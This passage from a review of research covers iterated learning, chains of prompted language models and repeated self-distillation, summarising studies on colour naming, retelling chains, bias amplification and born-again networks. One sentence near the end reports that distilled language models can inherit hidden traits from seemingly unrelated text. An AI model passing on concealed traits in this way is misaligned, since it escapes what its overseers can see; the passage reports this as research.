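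Another application is vision-language models, which learn to match pictures with text. Most of them can't distinguish "a girl in white facing a man in black" from the same scene with the colours swapped, and earlier work suggests that bigger models and more data don't help. *Iterated Learning Improves Compositionality in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, 2024) reports a training method that repeatedly replaces the language part of the model. On SugarCrepe, a test of this ability, the method improved on the standard model, CLIP, by 4.7% with one training set and 4.0% with a larger one. These gains are useful but much smaller than those in the game with 64 objects.

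Iterated learning can also work inside a single network. *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) treats the main body of an image model as the speaker and its final layers as the listener. The message between them is an internal representation, which the method makes roughly discrete. Repeatedly resetting and relearning this representation helped the model handle new combinations of features in several controlled image tasks.

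Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, changed what a new speaker imitates. Their listener reconstructs a picture from the speaker's message. The new speaker can use different messages from the old speaker's, as long as the old listener reconstructs the same pictures from the new messages. Two further pressures encourage short, informative messages and different messages for different pictures.

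Topographic similarity rose from 0.244 to 0.292 on pictures of coloured shapes, compared with 0.257 for ordinary imitation of messages. On pictures of a robot arm, it rose from 0.133 to 0.153, compared with 0.135 for ordinary imitation. The reconstructions became slightly better for the shapes but worse for the robot arm, where the error rose from 0.015 to 0.020.

The messages were also harder for other programs to use. A simple classifier identified features of the coloured shapes with 45% accuracy from the messages, compared with 72% from the best conventional representation. Most of this loss probably comes from encoding pictures as discrete symbols, since an earlier method that also used symbols reached only 34%. All the pictures were synthetic, with a known list of features, so the results may not apply to photographs.

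### When the inputs decide the outcome

The same chain can succeed or fail depending on how the experimenters present the meanings. In Guo, Ren and colleagues (2019), *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning*, a speaker had to tell a listener how many objects of two kinds were in a bag, from none to five of each. The speaker received this information as two separate numbers, a picture, or an unordered collection of the objects.

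Compositional languages developed with the numbers and the pictures, but not with the unordered collection. Guo and colleagues then measured how quickly new networks learned different languages. Given unordered collections, listeners learned an unstructured language faster than a compositional one, so learning along the chain gave structure no advantage. The team ran each chain only once because of the computing time, but had seen little variation in earlier trials.

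The failure may be partly due to the measure they used. *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (2019) used different measures of distance between meanings and between messages, and reports that iterated learning did make languages more compositional with this kind of input. Perkins also found that two common measures, topographic similarity and accuracy on new combinations, can disagree. In some of his chains one rose while the other fell, although the two moved closely together in the experiments by Ren and colleagues.

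Perkins's broader concern is that when each colour and each shape has its own slot in the input, the meanings are already compositional before learning begins. A chain may then only copy the experimenters' structure into its messages. His own chains with images still became somewhat more compositional, so such inputs aren't strictly necessary, but they seem to make the task much easier. A network that has to discover features for itself may also find different ones than people do.

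Most chains of neural networks have a single speaker in each generation. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) instead trains populations of networks that both speak and listen, without any human language. These populations could behave differently from single-speaker chains, because human learners with several teachers can preserve variation that a chain of individuals would lose.

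## Chains of prompted language models

A language model can learn from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Researchers can build a chain from this by showing a model some labelled examples, asking it to label new items, and putting a random sample of its answers into the next prompt. The model has no memory of earlier prompts, so each prompt starts a new generation.

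All the learners in such a chain have the same weights. If their instructions are also the same, they share a prior, as Griffiths and Kalish's theorem assumes. People in a chain share a prior only roughly.

### Reading out a model's prior

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used such chains to estimate GPT-4's priors, the probabilities it assigns before it is given any evidence. In one task, they gave the model the current age of a randomly chosen man and asked what age he would reach. If it answered 78, they drew a random age between 1 and 78 for the next prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each. According to the theorem, if a model samples from its posterior, its answers will eventually follow its prior for lifespans.

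The other tasks covered causes and effects, coin flips, and everyday quantities such as the length of poems and the baking time of cakes. For most of these, GPT-4's priors looked similar to those from earlier chains of people. Zhu and Griffiths had only the published graphs of the human results, so they compared the two by eye.

GPT-4 differed most clearly from people on the lengths of pharaohs' reigns, because its estimates were more realistic. People overestimate these reigns, apparently because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt.

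If the prior recovered from the chains is real, it should also predict the model's answers to new questions. Zhu and Griffiths tested this by comparing GPT-4's answers to questions about causes with the predictions of Bayesian models that used different priors. For causes that produce an effect, the recovered prior's predictions correlated with GPT-4's answers only slightly better than those of a flat prior, which treats all strengths of cause as equally likely (0.86 versus 0.85). The difference was larger for causes that prevent an effect (0.79 versus 0.72).

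The coin flips are harder to interpret. GPT-4 received the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100. The researchers then simulated ten flips of a coin with the predicted bias and put the results in the next prompt. The predictions drifted towards 0 and 100, as if GPT-4's starting assumption were that most coins land the same way nearly every time.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, give another possible explanation. Suppose a model has no expectations and simply repeats the proportion it saw, so that 3 heads in 10 become 30 in 100. The number of heads h in each round then follows

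hₙ₊₁ ~ Binomial(10, hₙ/10).

Once chance produces ten heads or none, the chain stays there. The expected number of heads never changes, so a chain that starts with 3 heads has a 30% chance of ending with all heads and a 70% chance of ending with all tails. The result looks like a prior for extremely biased coins, although the model has no such prior. Chance eliminates competing words in much the same way when speakers copy them at random. Each round removes on average a tenth of the remaining variation (the proportion of heads times the proportion of tails), so twelve rounds are enough for a large effect.

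Cui and Yu test for sampling by varying the starting number. A chain of samplers settles into the same distribution wherever it starts, unlike a chain that only repeats proportions. GPT-4o-mini failed the test because its chains ended with all heads about as often as the starting proportion predicted. Chains of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around half heads from every start. GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could get stuck only at all heads, and they nearly always did. In the lifespan task, all six models reached similar distributions from every start.

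Cui and Yu didn't test the original GPT-4, so its coin prior could be real. But Zhu and Griffiths started their coin chains at 30%, 50% and 70% heads, which average 50%, so repetition alone would also have produced a roughly even split between the two extremes. Whether a language model behaves like a sampler seems to depend on the model and the task.

### How a slight preference grows

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues studied maximisers, which always adopt the hypothesis with the highest posterior. They argue that a long chain of maximisers ends up with one hypothesis,

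h* = argmax P(h), over all h in H.

P(h) is the shared prior, and H is the set of hypotheses that survive any filtering between generations. The chain may also stop at a local maximum, a hypothesis with a higher prior than its neighbours but not the highest overall. In practice, a slight preference can become a near-certainty, and a filter can change which preference becomes dominant. The result can't hold for every chain of maximisers, because those in the earlier example with one mark per learner kept switching between languages.

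To test the idea, the team gave models a puzzle about which objects turn on a light. A model saw whether the light was on for a few combinations of objects, then wrote a rule that classed each object as "on", "off" or "undetermined". It then used its rule to produce examples for the next generation. With five objects, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible rules. The models started uncertain, but within a few generations they put nearly all their probability on one rule.

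The researchers then created a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. The instruction has nothing to do with what turns on the light, but the chains drifted towards rules that classed the screen as "off". They generally drifted faster when the wording was more suggestive and when the examples gave less evidence against such rules. A prompt chain therefore measures the bias of a model together with its instructions, and a careless phrase in the prompt can change the rule the chain ends with.

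In another experiment, the "off" rule was the one the team wanted. At the end of each generation, either the model or a separate program checked whether the current rule explained the eight original examples, and the model could then revise it. The table gives the share of chains that ended with a rule that explained all eight examples and classed the screen as "off":

| Model | No check | Model checks its own rule | Program checks the rule |
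|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, older version | 15% | 20% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, newer version | 0% | 35% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10% | not tested | 30% |

Without a check, the final rules explained only about five or six of the eight original examples, because mistakes built up along the chain. The program helped every model, but Claude 3 Haiku did worse when it checked its own work. These percentages come from few chains, so small differences mean little. Besides filtering, the check brought the original examples back in every generation, a link to the start that most chains of people don't have.

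Ren and colleagues also tried a task without an explicit rule. A model was given 20 acronyms with their expansions, such as IL for "infinite loop", and wrote 20 more, which became the examples for the next round. When 4 of the first 20 acronyms were common words, 94% were common words by the end. When a filter passed on only uncommon acronyms, 25% of those the model wrote were still common words. A filter that favoured long, common words increased the acronyms' average length to 5.9 letters, compared with 4.4 without a filter.

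### Naming colours in English

Imel and Zaslavsky ran the language-model experiment closest to the human colour chains. They first asked 39 models to name the 330 colours of the World Colour Survey, choosing from 14 English words. The models came from the Gemini, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Olmo 2 and GPT-2 families. Each prompt described one colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, such as [0.28, 0.13, 0.27].

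Only a few models named colours much as English speakers do, with Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 coming closest. Many others made fewer distinctions than English does, and some of the weakest produced no coherent categories. Larger models generally did better, as did those with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. But Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters and instruction tuning, still matched English less well than the best models. A few models named colours more like speakers of much less widely spoken languages in the survey, such as Mayoruna, than like English speakers.

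Olmo 2's developers published versions from different stages of its training, so the researchers could see when its colour naming improved. Its match with English colour naming rose only slightly during the long first stage, on up to 6 trillion tokens. It then jumped within the first 1,000 steps of a second stage that included academic text and examples of instructions.

Among the models that could also take images, showing a coloured square instead of numbers helped the smaller ones but not the larger ones. Describing the colours in CIELAB coordinates made the four best models worse, although distances in CIELAB more closely match the differences people see between colours. A likely reason is that red, green and blue values often appear next to colour names online, while CIELAB values are much rarer. The models' colour knowledge therefore seems to depend partly on a familiar notation.

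### Colour chains with invented words

Imel and Zaslavsky ran the chains with four instruction-tuned models: Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). They closely followed the procedure of Xu and colleagues and reused that experiment's random starting data for the chains with two to six words. They added chains with 14 words to match their English task.

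The prompts contained six examples per word, each written as three numbers followed by a word such as *Tovo* or *Feglu*. The researchers called the numbers "features" and never mentioned colour. The model labelled all 330 colours one at a time, with the examples and its ten latest answers in its prompt. The researchers then drew a new random set of examples from these labels. Chains ran for up to 13 generations, as in the human experiment.

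All four models moved from random systems towards the IB curve, which marks the best possible trade-off between complexity and accuracy. They came close to it in about four generations, roughly as quickly as people had. Their systems also became more similar to those of human languages. Many chains first gained complexity, then slowly lost it while staying near the curve.

Only Gemini's final systems covered the range of complexity found in human languages. The other three models' systems ended up at the simple end. This might reflect a stronger preference for simplicity, but in the chains with 14 words, the models also had trouble using their prompts, which contained 84 examples. Only Gemini ever repeated at least 80% of the labels in its prompt, and it did so only sometimes. With two to six words, all four models reached 80% in every generation.

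Smaller models did much worse. In 20 chains with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, 19 ended with a single word for everything and one ended with two words. The category system passed along a prompt chain can therefore deteriorate even though the model's weights stay fixed. Zhu and Griffiths had argued that prompt chains avoid model collapse because no training takes place, but this protects only the weights. The collapsed chains still ended on the IB curve, because a one-word system has no efficiency loss.

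### How human-like are the results?

The researchers shifted each system around the circle of hues to test whether the position of its borders mattered. The shift made Gemini's systems less efficient and less similar to human languages, which suggests that their original borders were in meaningful places. The results for the other three models were less conclusive.

The researchers also replaced the language model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each colour the label of the most similar example. Gemini's systems were more efficient than the classifier's and more similar to human languages, so Gemini was doing more than grouping similar numbers. The other models' systems were less similar to human languages than the classifier's. But the researchers made this comparison only for 14 words, where the other models had trouble with their prompts and there were no human chains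 to compare. The same test with two to six words would show more about how the models compare with people.

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that Gemini has a human-like bias towards efficient categories and isn't merely imitating its training data. The invented words rule out the simplest kind of imitation, but Gemini may still have recognised the numbers as colours, since colours are often written in computer code as three values between 0 and 1. Gemini's chains also became more efficient and more similar to human languages than the human chains had, which would be less surprising if Gemini were drawing on colour vocabulary it had already learned.

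A further experiment gives this explanation some support. The researchers had Gemini name the 64 circles from Carr and colleagues' experiment, which differ in size and in the angle of a line inside. When they described each circle with two numbers, Gemini struggled. They suggest that nothing online would have taught it what a circle described this way looks like. They therefore switched to images, and orderly categories appeared.

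These categories differed from the ones people had developed. In the four example chains that Imel and Zaslavsky show, Gemini divided the circles into compact regions using both size and angle. The human chains had produced stripes, which Carr and colleagues took as a sign of a preference for simplicity. Gemini may have formed compact regions because it prefers informative systems, or because it doesn't separate the two dimensions as people do. Imel and Zaslavsky call this test preliminary and haven't measured how efficient Gemini's category systems are.

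The source of the bias is an open question. Imel and Zaslavsky mention training data, instruction tuning and model size as possibilities. One way to test the role of colour knowledge would be to rotate the colour space, so that distances stay the same but the values no longer look like amounts of red, green and blue. If Gemini still reached human-like categories, recognising colours couldn't be the reason. No one seems to have published a repeat of the colour chains with models released in 2026. More of these models might cover the human range because of better in-context learning.

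### Pairs of people and models

In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven and colleagues added a listener. They compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of language models and 15 mixed pairs. The model was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Each picture showed one, two or three copies of one of three shapes, in one of three colours, which made 27 combinations. Each player first learned random words for 15 of them. The players then took turns naming a picture so that their partner could pick it out from four.

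Human pairs improved from 52% correct in the first round to 80% in the fourth. Model pairs coordinated within the first round but didn't improve after that. Mixed pairs did worst, at about 66%, but still far above the 25% expected from guessing.

At the end, each player named all 27 pictures. The languages of the model pairs differed from the human ones in several ways:

- Only 62% of the words were unique, compared with 84% for people.
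- The words were longer and reused the same pieces more often.
- The pieces came in a more fixed order.

People's languages were more varied. Some people repeated a word to show number, as in *pufepufe* for two green shapes.

In earlier human experiments, the need to communicate usually kept words distinct. It didn't prevent duplicates here, perhaps because the listener had only four pictures to choose from. A word with several meanings still works if only one of them is on the screen. The researchers also suggest that their instruction to communicate successfully may have been too weak. Rewarding success might therefore produce distinct words only if the choices were also harder.

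The mixed pairs' languages were closer to those of people than to those of models, with shorter and more varied words. The simulations by Navarro and colleagues would predict this if people had the stronger biases. But the experiment's design may also have contributed, because the model's only memory was a word list in its prompt, in which new words replaced old ones, leaving little to preserve its earlier habits. A model that had acquired the same preferences through training might change less.

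These pairs didn't pass their languages on to new players, but model pairs in an earlier experiment by the same group, *Searching for Structure* (2024), taught theirs to later generations. The languages quickly became easier for models to learn, but their non-human features also became stronger. This is direct evidence that a chain can make a language both more orderly and less human-like.

Languages invented by teams of models also differ in how easily they pass to newcomers, as *GlossoGen* (2026) found by replacing members of the teams. Such differences are necessary for selection in which languages compete and the most learnable ones survive. Chains with only one language can't show this kind of selection.

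### Retelling a text many times

In a retelling chain, a model receives a text, writes a new version and passes it to the next model. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models. They started from 20 texts written by people, including scientific abstracts, and asked the models to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length at every step.

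They looked for attractors, or values towards which texts move from many different starting points. To find them, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial one:

final = a + s · initial.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a/(1 − s), which is the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 − s. Suppose a = 400 characters and s = 0.6, so the attractor is at 1,000 characters and has a strength of 0.4. A text of 2,000 characters would shrink to 1,600 after one chain and 1,360 after a second, and would continue to approach 1,000 with further chains. If s were 0, every text would reach the attractor in a single chain.

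Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, because open-ended instructions leave more room for a model's own tendencies. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions had different attractors for length and difficulty, so later training can change where a chain ends.

The result of a single step often predicted the result of the whole chain poorly. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B at first produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B, but after nine generations Llama's texts were much less toxic than Mistral's. Developers who compare models only on single answers would miss this reversal.

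Perez and colleagues ran no chains of people, so their results don't directly show how models differ from people. But texts tended to get shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B and longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. People can't match both trends, so at least some of these models must differ from people.

Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) directly compared retellings by people and by ChatGPT in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*. A later review, *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, reports that 55 to 60% of the words and concepts in each human retelling were new. ChatGPT added fewer new ones. A chain of people may therefore keep changing the details of a story long after a chain of models has settled into a fixed version.

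Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested a more recent model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. In each of 100 chains, they asked it to pass on the important parts of a 195-word news article 100 times in a row. On average, about nine of the article's 26 pieces of information survived. Most losses came in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to last, while quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt disappeared.

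People also simplify stories and forget where claims came from. Earlier research found that emotional content spreads especially well among people, but it weakened in the model chains. Texts that began with different levels of certainty all moved towards a moderate level. Human readers found the final versions more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them, so readers' approval is a poor test of whether a chain has preserved the original content.

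### What prompt chains leave out

Prompt chains are good at revealing the biases a trained model brings to a task. The model is the same in every generation, so experimenters can change one part of the prompt and attribute any difference in outcome to that change, as long as they run enough chains to rule out chance. They can also detect preferences too weak to notice in a single answer.

Chains of prompted models cannot show what retraining does to a model. When a new generation trains on the old one's output, its weights change, and this can affect topics that were not in the training examples. In a prompt chain, only the prompt changes. If the word for green drops out of the chain, the model's concept of green is unchanged, and it will use the word normally in its next conversation.

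A prompt is also a much narrower bottleneck than a training set, with at most 84 examples in the colour chains. Training may also favour different patterns from in-context learning, because some patterns take longer to learn by gradient descent.

Some results from prompted chains also hold when models are retrained. Ren and colleagues found that a preference for long answers also grew when they repeatedly trained a model on rankings of its own answers. The growth slowed when they asked the judge to favour concise answers. But Guo and colleagues found changes in retrained models that a steadily growing bias doesn't explain. For example, compositionality did not consistently rise or fall throughout their chains.

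## What repeated distillation keeps and discards

Unlike a prompt chain, distillation produces new weights, so whatever a student fails to learn is missing from the model itself. Later students can't recover it unless the original data or another teacher supplies it.

The simplest case is a classifier, a network that sorts pictures into classes. It gives each class k a score zₖ and turns the scores into probabilities:

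pₖ = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

The number τ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 gives the network's ordinary probabilities, and higher temperatures make them more even. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, train students by minimising

(1 − α)·D(T_τ‖S_τ) + α·D(Y‖S),

averaged over the training pictures. T_τ and S_τ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature τ, and S is the student's at temperature 1. Y puts all the probability on the correct class, and α is the weight of these original labels. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that DeepSeek also uses, but with student and teacher swapped. It grows large when the student gives almost no probability to a class to which the teacher gives some.

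### What one picture can teach

Suppose a teacher model is given a photograph of a husky and assigns a score of 10 to "dog", 7 to "wolf", 5 to "cat" and 0 to "truck".

| | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original label | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher, temperature 1 | 94.6% | 4.7% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| Teacher, temperature 4 | 54% | 26% | 16% | 4% |

Each training step changes the student's score for a class in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own. An untrained student gives each of the four classes 25%. If it trains on the original label, its score for "dog" rises by 75 units and the other three each fall by 25, so it learns no difference between "wolf" and "truck". If it trains on the teacher's probabilities at temperature 4, "dog" rises by 29 and "wolf" by 1, while "cat" falls by 9 and "truck" by 21. The student begins to learn from a single picture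 that huskies look more like wolves than cats, and least like trucks.

A student could learn this from the original labels, but only indirectly, by finding that many pictures of dogs and wolves share features. Soft labels also distinguish between members of the same class, so a poodle would probably get a lower wolf probability than the husky.

Lanzillotta and colleagues tested whether these resemblances matter or whether any softening of the labels would work as well. They compared distillation with label smoothing, which spreads a little probability evenly over all the wrong classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, students trained on a tenth of the teacher's pictures with the original labels got 35% of test pictures right. Smoothing raised this by 0.4 percentage points, and the teacher's soft labels raised it by 25. With all the pictures, the soft labels added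 only 2 points. Replacing the teacher's probabilities with its single best answer reduced the benefit, especially when pictures were scarce.

### How repeated rounds simplify

In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) gave the first rigorous account of what happens when a model is trained repeatedly on its own predictions. The models in their analysis predict numbers instead of classes. Each new student trains on the same inputs as its teacher, with the teacher's predictions replacing the original labels.

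The theory treats a learned function as a sum of basis functions, which are fixed patterns present in different amounts, like the notes in a chord. Each pattern has a strength d, which measures how easily the learner fits it. In ridge regression, a standard method that penalises complicated functions, one round of learning multiplies the amount of each pattern by

d/(d + λ),

where λ is the size of the penalty. Strong patterns pass through almost intact and weak ones shrink to almost nothing. With a penalty of 1 and patterns of strength 10, 1 and 0.1, the multipliers are 0.91, 0.5 and 0.09. The table counts the first fit to the original labels as round 1, so five rounds are one ordinary fit and four distillations.

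| Rounds | Strong pattern (d = 10) | Medium pattern (d = 1) | Weak pattern (d = 0.1) | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.008 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.0008 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.000006 | 1.68 |

The last column shows why a little self-distillation can help and a lot can harm. Its values are for a case in which the truth consists only of the strong pattern, in an amount of 3, and noise with a variance of 1 affects the labels in all three patterns. The first distillation reduces overfitting by removing more noise than truth, so the expected squared error falls. Later rounds have little noise left to remove, so they mostly remove truth and cause underfitting.

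Uneven shrinking can also move items from one category to another. Suppose an item belongs to category A if its patterns add up to a positive number, and to B otherwise. One exceptional item has 1 from the strong pattern and −3 from the medium one, so its sum is −2 and it belongs to B. The first fit gives it 0.91 − 1.50 = −0.59, so it stays in B. After one distillation the sum is 0.83 − 0.75 = 0.08, which puts it in A. The student saw this item and its teacher's exact prediction for it, so missing examples can't explain the change.

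In the version that Mobahi and colleagues analyse, the penalty varies between rounds. Each student is the simplest function whose average squared error on its teacher's predictions is at most ε. As the predictions shrink, this rule allows a heavier penalty in every round. Eventually the predictions are so small that a function equal to zero everywhere is accurate enough, and the chain collapses to it. With a fixed penalty, the patterns would keep shrinking without this collapse.

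The collapse can't happen before round

(R − 1)/κ,

where R is the typical size of the original labels divided by that of the permitted error, and κ is the strongest pattern's strength divided by the weakest's. This guarantee is loose. In the example above κ is 100, so the labels would have to be about 100 times as large as the permitted error to guarantee even one round.

Mobahi and colleagues then trained chains of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ten runs per setting. Accuracy on the original training labels fell with each round, while accuracy on new pictures first rose and then declined, as the theory predicts. They saw similar behaviour with a different type of network and with the usual classification loss. They also trained networks without distillation, stopping when the training error matched that of a distilled student. These networks performed differently on new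 pictures, so self-distillation has a different effect from stopping training early.

### A drift towards zero instead of a prior

Repeated self-distillation resembles a chain of people whose category systems drift towards what the learners already expect. The match is partly exact, because ridge regression is also a form of Bayesian inference. It finds the function with the highest posterior, given a prior centred on zero with variance d for each pattern, and label noise with variance λ. A self-distillation chain with a fixed penalty is therefore a chain of maximisers, and it moves towards the hypothesis with the highest prior, which is the zero function.

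If each learner with this prior instead drew a function from its posterior and taught the next with noisy labels, the functions would settle into the prior distribution, with variances of 10, 1 and 0.1 for the three patterns. The starting point's influence would fade at the same rate as in self-distillation, because the expected amount of each pattern shrinks by the same factor per round. The outcome differs because sampling, unlike self-distillation, also adds new variation from the prior each round.

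The analogy fails in other ways too. Every student sees all the inputs with exact predictions, so there is no transmission bottleneck in the usual sense. The penalty plays the role that missing examples play in a human chain. When the penalty grows from round to round, the learners also don't share a prior, so Griffiths and Kalish's theorem doesn't apply. A human chain that loses its original categories usually ends with other usable ones, but a distilled model that predicts zero for every input doesn't distinguish any categories.

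### Born-again networks

Practice came before theory. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, had already shown that a student could outperform a teacher of exactly the same design. They trained a network, created a new one with random weights, trained it on the old one's probabilities, and repeated the process. These are the error rates on CIFAR-100 for four sizes of a network called DenseNet:

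| Approximate number of weights | First teacher | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 18.25% | 17.61% | 17.22% | 16.59% |
| 16 million | 17.69% | 16.62% | 16.44% | 16.72% |
| 22 million | 17.16% | 16.26% | 16.30% | 15.50% |
| 50 million | 16.87% | 16.13% | 16.13% | not trained |

Most of the chains improved quickly at first, then unevenly. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset, the gains were small and the largest networks got slightly worse. Chains of three students are too short to show the later decline that Mobahi and colleagues found in longer ones.

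Furlanello and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit came from similarities between classes. They left the teacher's top probability in place but shuffled the others, so that a husky's 4.7% for "wolf" might go to "truck". Averaged over the four sizes, ordinary soft labels reduced the error by 1.0 percentage points in a single generation, and shuffled ones reduced it by 0.4. Part of the benefit must therefore come from something else, such as information about how confident the teacher is in each picture, so a student can become more accurate without learning more about which things are alike.

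The image students did better without the original labels than with them. Language models trained on a collection of English text improved only if they learned from the original text as well as the teacher. Furlanello and colleagues suggest this is because the image teachers usually got every training picture right, so their answers already contained the labels, while the language teachers were far from predicting their training text perfectly.

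### Original labels as an anchor

Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, worked out what happens when every round mixes the original labels with the teacher's predictions. If the labels always have the weight α, the chain no longer shrinks to zero. It converges to the function that a single ridge regression would find with a penalty of λ/α, so after any number of rounds each pattern keeps at least the share

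d/(d + λ/α).

With a penalty of 1 and a weight of 0.25 on the original labels, the three patterns in the example settle at 0.71, 0.20 and 0.02. The exceptional item still moves to category A, because 0.71 − 3·0.20 is positive. With a weight of 0.5, the patterns settle at 0.83, 0.33 and 0.05, and the exceptional item stays in category B. A small weight on the original labels is enough to prevent collapse, but preserving the exceptions can require a much larger one.

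Like the outsider who always spoke language B in the earlier example, the original labels supply the same evidence in every generation, so the starting point never loses its influence.

In *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) proved that extra rounds of self-distillation never make linear regression worse if one chooses the best mixture weights for all the rounds together. This is consistent with the theory of Mobahi and colleagues, in which students have no access to the original labels after the first fit. Each additional round adds another adjustable weight. With three patterns of different strength, three rounds are enough to set each pattern's multiplier separately, so one could keep the strongest pattern and delete the other two. More rounds than patterns bring no further benefit.

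The best repeated distillation can divide the error by as much as the number of input dimensions, but only if the truth lies along the strongest pattern in the data. On real regression tasks, Pareek and colleagues reduced the error by up to 47%. More recently, *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) reported that when a few patterns in the data stand out from the rest, one round of distillation for each of those patterns is enough for optimal performance within a broad class of methods.

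The best weight for the teacher can be negative. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) proved in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* that a student with the best mixture beats its teacher at any penalty, except where a slight change in the penalty would not change the teacher's error. If the teacher's penalty is too heavy, the student should move away from the teacher's predictions. In the example, a weight of −1 on the teacher and 2 on the original labels changes the multipliers from 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09 to 0.99, 0.75 and 0.17, which undoes some of the shrinking. In tests on real data and on features from an image network, the best weight was between 0 and 1 only for a narrow range of penalties.

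So self-distillation doesn't have to degrade a model, and Dang and colleagues contrast their result with model collapse. But the guarantee depends on having the original labels and using them to choose the weights. A developer who has only a competitor's answers doesn't have those labels, and is closer to the case in which every round shrinks the patterns further. The best mixture is also defined as the one that predicts the labels most accurately, so it could still remove a distinction people care about.

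### When students copy more than answers

Two networks can give the same answers but represent their inputs differently. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common way to compare these representations. For each network, it measures how similar the internal features are for every pair of inputs, then compares the two tables of similarities. A value of 1 means that the tables match apart from an overall scale factor. This is much like checking whether two people who use the same words also agree about which things are alike.

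Lanzillotta and colleagues found that distilled image classifiers developed internal representations more like their teachers' than classifiers trained on the original labels did, although they had learned only from the teachers' outputs. Distilled students that started from different random weights also resembled one another more closely. The advantage over label training was largest when students had only a small fraction of the teacher's data. This may be because a few hard labels are compatible with many ways of representing the pictures, and the teacher's soft labels rule out more of them. The comparison is between students that saw equally few pictures, so it doesn't mean that giving a student less data makes it a more faithful copy.

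Distilled students also agreed with the teacher's top answer more often. Agreement rose along with accuracy but never reached 100%. When students had more data than the teacher, training on the original labels eventually worked better than distillation.

The language models in the same study often became less like their teachers inside than models trained on ordinary text. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, offers a mathematical reason why outputs and features can come apart. Suppose a layer of a network produces features H and the next layer multiplies them by weights W. For any rotation Q,

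(HQ)(QᵀW) = HW,

so one can rotate the features and adjust the next layer to compensate without changing any answer. The particular numbers inside a network are therefore partly arbitrary, and a student that copies the answers has no need to reproduce them.

CKA ignores such rotations, so they alone don't explain the low similarity that Lanzillotta and colleagues measured. But Han's experiments with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models show that models with very similar features can produce very different outputs. Han damaged a model and then trained it until its internal similarity to the original was about 0.99. It still predicted text extremely badly, and its next-token predictions almost never matched the original's. Training on the original's output probabilities brought the match back to 98% without making the features any more similar, but only on the kinds of text used in training.

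Developers can also make students copy features directly. In *RAPID*, Swift and Psounis (2026) trained small Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on the internal activations of larger ones, alongside the usual targets. The teacher's activations have more dimensions than the student's, so Swift and Psounis compressed the teacher's with a fixed random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between points. The students' features matched the teacher's about as closely as they do with the usual trained projection, or more closely. But the Gemma students scored about 25% on two tests with four answer options, no better than guessing, so the study is weak evidence that similar features bring similar abilities.

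Some student models copy details that their training doesn't require. *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?* (2026) examines image generators that turn random noise into pictures. The student only had to match its teacher's overall range of pictures, but it tended to turn each sample of noise into the same picture as the teacher did. In a chain of distillations, such copying could preserve a teacher's quirks that the loss doesn't require. Language models can also inherit hidden traits, even from text that seems unrelated to those traits.

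Other students keep the teacher's range of actions but use it less evenly. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a smaller coding agent trained on recordings of Claude's work. The student used all the same types of action, but the entropy of its choices was 0.41 bits lower because one round of distillation had made the rarer actions rarer. Models trained on generated text similarly tend to lose rare content first.

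A student language model might therefore sort things into the same categories as its teacher but differ in which things it represents internally as similar. If the teacher's similarities matched people's, distillation on outputs alone could lose that match without any visible difference between the student's answers and the teacher's.

### Easy for a network, simple for a person

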